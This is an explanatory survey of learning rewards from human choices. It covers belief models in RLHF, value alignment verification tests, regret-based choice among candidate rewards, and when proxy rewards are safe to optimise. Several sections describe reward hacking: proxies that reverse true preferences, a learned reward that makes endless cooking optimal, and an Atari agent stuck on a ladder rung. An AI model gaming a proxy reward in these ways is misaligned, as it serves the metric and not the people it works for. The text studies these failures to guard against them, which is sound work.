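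Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot in the same corner. One of them believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. After about 15,000 comparisons of three-step histories, the method recovered the shared reward from either person with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the person's expectations about the future were larger, and faster when both histories in a pair ended in the same state.

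The method depends on people choosing roughly as it assumes, though it tolerates more deviation than competing methods do. The table shows whether an observer who knows the environment and has unlimited comparisons would infer a reward that matches the person's goals.

| How the person really chooses | Observer assumes reward so far | Observer assumes advantage | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
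|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | yes | no | yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Advantage, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

If people with wrong beliefs judge each action against what they think is the best one, none of the three models recovers their goals. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that people see every step of the histories they compare, so their method would not catch the hidden CUDA error. They suggest combining their method with Lang and colleagues' approach.

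### What people think the agent can do

Anyone who predicts how a history will continue is also predicting how well the agent will act. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ask whether people should consider the agent's ability when they compare behaviours. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if people prefer it and the trained car drives badly, the car may go over the edge.

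They argue that people should judge each action by what the agent will be able to do after training. In simulations on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, the agent took some share of its steps at random, and the simulated person's estimate of that share could be right or wrong. When half the steps were random, the agent scored −7.36 on average if the person knew this and −8.45 if the person assumed flawless execution. When 10% were random, it scored 1.47 if the person knew this and 3.11 if the person assumed flawless execution, so an accurate view of the agent does not always lead to a better score.

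Real people do seem to consider an agent's ability when they judge how it should behave. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, all legal. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious drives (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

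Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's known limits, or regularly showing them its current behaviour. This makes sense if the aim is a good policy for that particular agent, but it is riskier if the aim is R\*, because an observer may mistake distrust of the driver for a dislike of fast roads. A better driver trained on the inferred reward would then drive slowly along the inland road for no reason. Marklund and Van Roy's method could in principle avoid part of this mistake, since doubts about what the car will do after the clip ends belong in V. But V does not include doubts about whether the car could safely repeat the drive in the clip, so the observer would still read those as part of what the person wants.

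## Testing a recovered reward and acting on it

An observer who has inferred a reward can rarely be sure it is the right one. Somebody can test the reward before a machine acts on it. If several rewards pass the test, the machine also needs a rule for choosing what to do.

### A driving test for robots

*Value Alignment Verification* proposes a "driver's test" of a few questions that any robot can take and a misaligned robot will fail. The person checks only whether the robot's policy, from every starting state, comes within ε of the optimal value under the person's own reward. This doesn't require recovering the robot's whole reward. A good test rarely passes a robot that falls short of this standard or fails one that meets it.

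The easiest case is a person who can write down their reward, and a robot that optimises a weighted sum of features known to both. For each state, the tester compares an action that is optimal for the person with one that isn't. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (μ(optimal action) − μ(other action)) > 0

where μ lists the discounted feature totals that follow from each action. Many of these conditions repeat one another, and the tester can drop the redundant ones. In the kitchen with three options, a person with (1, 2) needs only two: the robot must prefer waiting to the biscuit, and waiting to going without. Both preferences must be strict, because a robot with the reward (0, 0) fits the person's behaviour and might still do anything.

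The tester can ask the robot which of two histories it prefers instead of looking at the weights. Two such questions are enough on a small island grid where the reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander about, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary cells than water. On random grids, tests of this type made no mistakes. The guarantee depends on the robot answering according to the reward it acts on.

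A robot with the reward (−1, 2) passes the kitchen test, though it will leave the person hungry when the kitchen closes. The tester can cover other environments by building two special ones, provided that the reward depends only on the state and the tester can see the robot's whole policy. Suppose the meal state is worth 2 per step, the biscuit state 1 and the hungry state 0. In the first environment, the robot can stay in the biscuit state forever or take a gamble with a 49% chance of the meal state forever and a 51% chance of the hungry state forever, so it should stay. In the second, the chance of the meal state is 51%, so it should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in both must value the biscuit at between 49% and 51% of the way from hunger to the meal. With more states, the tester sets up such a gamble in each of them, and two environments are still enough. Amin and Singh showed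 that the number of environments needed to learn the reward from scratch grows with the logarithm of the accuracy.

If a tester can only watch a robot's actions and knows nothing about how it chooses them, no finite test can certify that the robot is aligned. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between waiting and the biscuit will wait ten times in a row in about one of every 1,000 ten-choice tests. The researchers tried three ways of picking revealing states in which to check the robot's action. The most accurate method only occasionally passed a misaligned robot, but it needed more checks than the shortest method.

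Most people can't write down their reward, so the test has to come from their preferences. In a driving simulation, a program asked a simulated person to compare pairs of drives, then kept only the comparisons that made useful test questions. The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons. In a pilot study, the researchers used their own preferences instead, and accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of rewards meant to be about half aligned. They counted a reward as aligned if the best drive under it seemed reasonable to them. They admit this doesn't check what the car would do in situations a sensible driver rarely reaches.

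### Predicting behaviour the observer has not seen

A more common check is to hide part of the recorded behaviour, infer the reward from the rest and test how well that reward predicts the hidden part. This can reveal that the behavioural model is wrong or that the observer has fitted chance patterns in a small sample. But it can't distinguish between rewards in the feasible set, since they all predict the same behaviour. A million hidden choices in the original kitchen would support (1, 2) and (10, 12) equally.

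Hidden behaviour from a different environment is much better evidence. If the meal takes twenty steps, a person with (1, 2) waits 32% of the time and a person with (10, 12) about once in 5,000 visits. How strongly a correct prediction supports a reward therefore depends on which rival rewards would have predicted something else. Even then, no prediction can rule out the opposite planner paired with the opposite reward.

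### Choosing when several rewards fit

Suppose again that a person always takes the biscuit. The observer has narrowed the explanations down to two and considers them equally likely. Either the person is short-sighted and has the reward (1, 2), or they are rational and have (2, 1). At a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that serves this person faces the following values:

| What the machine does | Value if (1, 2) is true | Value if (2, 1) is true | Average | Largest regret |
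|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the meal | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| Takes the biscuit | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Takes the biscuit 58% of the time | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Finds out, then acts | 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |

**Optimising one best guess** is the simplest rule, but when two candidates are equally likely, the choice between them is arbitrary. The rule can also lead to the worse action when one candidate is more likely. If (1, 2) has a probability of 55%, optimising the best guess means waiting, which is worth 1.40 on average, while the biscuit is worth 1.45. Waiting is better only when that probability is above 58%, because waiting when the person prefers biscuits loses more reward than the opposite mistake.

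Many methods also pick their best guess at the reward by convention. Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a bad policy, and suggest using random behaviour if there is no natural choice. For a perfect person who always waits in the two-option kitchen, that comparison gives the reward (0, 1), which keeps a machine waiting in the slow kitchen.

**Averaging** uses both candidates and favours the biscuit, by 1.5 to 1.35. It needs probabilities, though, and behaviour can't supply all of them.

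**Minimising the largest regret** does not require probabilities. If the machine must pick one option outright, this rule also favours the biscuit, whose largest regret is 0.8, compared with 1.1 for the alternative. A machine that can randomise does better by taking the biscuit 58% of the time, which limits the expected regret to 0.46 in either case. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) notes that the best policy by this standard is often a random one, though a person may not want their lunch chosen at random.

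*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) explains how to find such a policy when there are infinitely many candidate rewards. The machine first finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of rewards. It then searches the whole feasible set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret, adds that reward to the list and repeats both steps. It stops when no reward in the set gives the policy more regret than those already on the list.

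They prefer regret to maximin, a more pessimistic rule that picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose the candidates are (1, 4) and (0.2, 0.1), so that the second person hardly cares about food. Maximin selects the biscuit because its worst-case value is 0.2, compared with 0.09 for waiting. Both of those values come from the second person, who has almost nothing at stake. But waiting can lose at most 0.11, while taking the biscuit can lose 2.6 if the first candidate is correct.

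The worst case also depends on which rewards the observer allows. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the feasible set is unbounded, so unless the observer adds limits, every policy could have infinite regret. Suppose a person has always waited, but the kitchen is now closed and the only options are the biscuit or nothing. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the person may dislike the biscuit by as much as 1 or like it by as much as 0.9, so the cautious machine serves nothing. If the lower limit is −0.5 instead, it serves the biscuit.

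Averages and regrets both require the candidates to be on the same scale, which often can't be inferred from behaviour. If the first candidate is (10, 20) instead of (1, 2), waiting is worth 9.45 on average and the biscuit 6. Multiplying (1, 2) by just 1.4 makes waiting the better choice by both average and regret.

### What a question is worth

If the machine can find out which candidate is true before it acts, it gets a reward of 1.8 in one case and 2 in the other, or 1.9 on average. Without asking, it can expect at most 1.5. A question that reveals the true candidate is therefore worth up to 0.4, and the machine should ask if interrupting the person reduces the reward by less than that. If the answer will also guide the next nine lunches, the question is worth up to 4 in total, ignoring discounting.

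However, a question only helps if the two candidates would answer it differently. "Do you want the biscuit now, or the meal in a while?" doesn't distinguish them, because the short-sighted person and the rational one would both choose the biscuit. "If both were on the table, which would you eat?" does, because the short-sighted person would eat the meal and the rational one would eat the biscuit.

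People also answer carelessly. The question is worth 0.31 if the answer is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.12 if it is wrong 30% of the time. If the answer is wrong more than 42% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the machine should take the biscuit whatever the person says.

The machine needs to ask only when the candidate rewards lead to different actions. In the original kitchen, for example, it has no reason to ask whether (1, 2) or (10, 12) is right, but it has one if the meal takes two steps. Regan and Boutilier use the policy with the smallest worst-case regret to find the rewards that matter most, and ask only about those. Their questions have the form "is this reward at least b?". Because people find such numbers hard to judge, the machine can instead offer a choice between getting the outcome in question for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.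 Regan and Boutilier found that a very imprecise reward was often enough to choose an optimal or nearly optimal policy.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A machine may also end up with a single reward that is nearly right and optimise it as hard as it can. Researchers call such a stand-in for the true reward a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can never mislead. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy favours one and the true reward favours the other.

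Suppose a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it still overlooks the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room.

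Even this proxy can fail if the robot's policy can be random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so switching to the first robot raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Once random policies are allowed, this can happen with every proxy that orders policies differently from the true reward, apart from the trivial case in which one of the two rewards makes all policies equal. Skalse and colleagues proved that considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

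Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead a machine to do harm. Their definition counts any reversal, however small. It also counts excellent policies that the proxy underrates but training is unlikely to find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Still, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski (2023) found that optimising past a critical point often lowers the true reward, and derived a rule for stopping in time. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy under controlled conditions, and checking that policy before anyone relies on it.

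### Mistaking a means for an end

Some small errors in a reward function are much worse than others. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a machine whose reward function assigns a small reward to a step that is useful only for what it leads to.

The three states in their example could describe a kitchen robot that idles, cooks and serves. While nobody is hungry, the robot idles and earns 0. At each step, someone gets hungry with a 1% chance, and the robot can then start cooking. Each step of cooking earns −1, and the robot can switch to serving at any time. Serving the meal earns 100, after which the robot goes back to idling. A good robot cooks for one step and serves, so it earns 99 in about 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. The worst possible robot cooks forever and earns −1 per step.

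Suppose the learned reward gives 1 for cooking instead of −1, with everything else correct. Then the good robot earns 101 in about 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, while the robot that cooks forever earns 1 per step. An error of 2 in a reward that goes up to 100 has made the worst policy optimal. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens when a learned reward mixes in any amount, however small, of the value of a state (the reward expected to follow from it), if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities to earn it are rare enough. With these numbers, a mixture of 97% reward and 3% value is enough.

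Ordinary reward learning can produce this error. When people compare short clips, they consider what is likely to happen next, as Marklund and Van Roy argued. Someone who sees the robot start cooking rates the clip highly because they expect a meal to follow. If the clips are single steps and the observer assumes that people count only the reward within each clip, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. Cooking then gets a reward of about 97 and serving about 99, relative to idling. Potential shaping can also reward progress, but it gives no extra reward for staying in the same state.

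A 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues found a real case. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that rewards learned in practice are exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect trouble wherever a valuable result is hard to repeat but a step towards it is easy to repeat.

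### Staying close to what the person does

An imperfect reward may still be a good guide to small improvements. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, and require only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated across the situations this policy reaches. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. The machine then optimises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, which is larger when the correlation is weaker.

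Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a version of the guarantee. First rescale the proxy so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²)

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the true reward, ρ is the correlation, and m is the new policy's average score on the proxy. The distance χ² compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. It is 1 less than the sum, over all states and actions, of the new policy's squared frequency divided by the base policy's frequency.

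Suppose the base policy is the behaviour of a noisy person whose true reward is (1, 2). This person waits 62% of the time, takes the biscuit 28% of the time and goes without 10% of the time. The machine has the wrong reward, (−1, 2). If we treat each option as a single choice worth its discounted value, the correlation between the two rewards is still 0.76. For a machine that always waits, χ² is 0.61, and the formula guarantees a gain of about 0.28 in the original units. The real gain is 0.40. The machine can therefore safely use this reward to correct the person's lapses, even though the reward for the biscuit is wrong.

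Developers of language models already penalise a model for straying from its base model, but they usually compare only the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states that the policies reach, because a single different turn can put a car on another road for the rest of the trip. They tested this on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and on a language model trained with human feedback. Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all four, while adding the penalty allowed the trained policies to improve on it. Liu and colleagues train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and in their experiments this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

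Both methods need a figure for the correlation, which nobody can calculate without knowing R\*. The correlation also leaves out actions that the base policy never takes. If the person has never ordered a takeaway, the true reward for one could be anything, and the guarantee doesn't cover a machine that orders one. If they order one once in 1,000 lunches, always ordering one gives a χ² of 999. Unless the proxy reward for takeaways is extremely high, the penalty rules them out, even if the person would love one every day.

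How much a machine can improve on a person in this way depends on the kind of mistakes the person makes. It can correct someone who usually waits but sometimes takes the biscuit. But if a person with reward (1, 2) takes the biscuit every time, waiting is infinitely far from their behaviour, so a machine that has to stay close to that behaviour takes the biscuit too, with a regret of 0.8. The same limit applies when the environment changes. If the person always waited, the machine will go on waiting in the slow kitchen, even if its reward correctly favours the biscuit.
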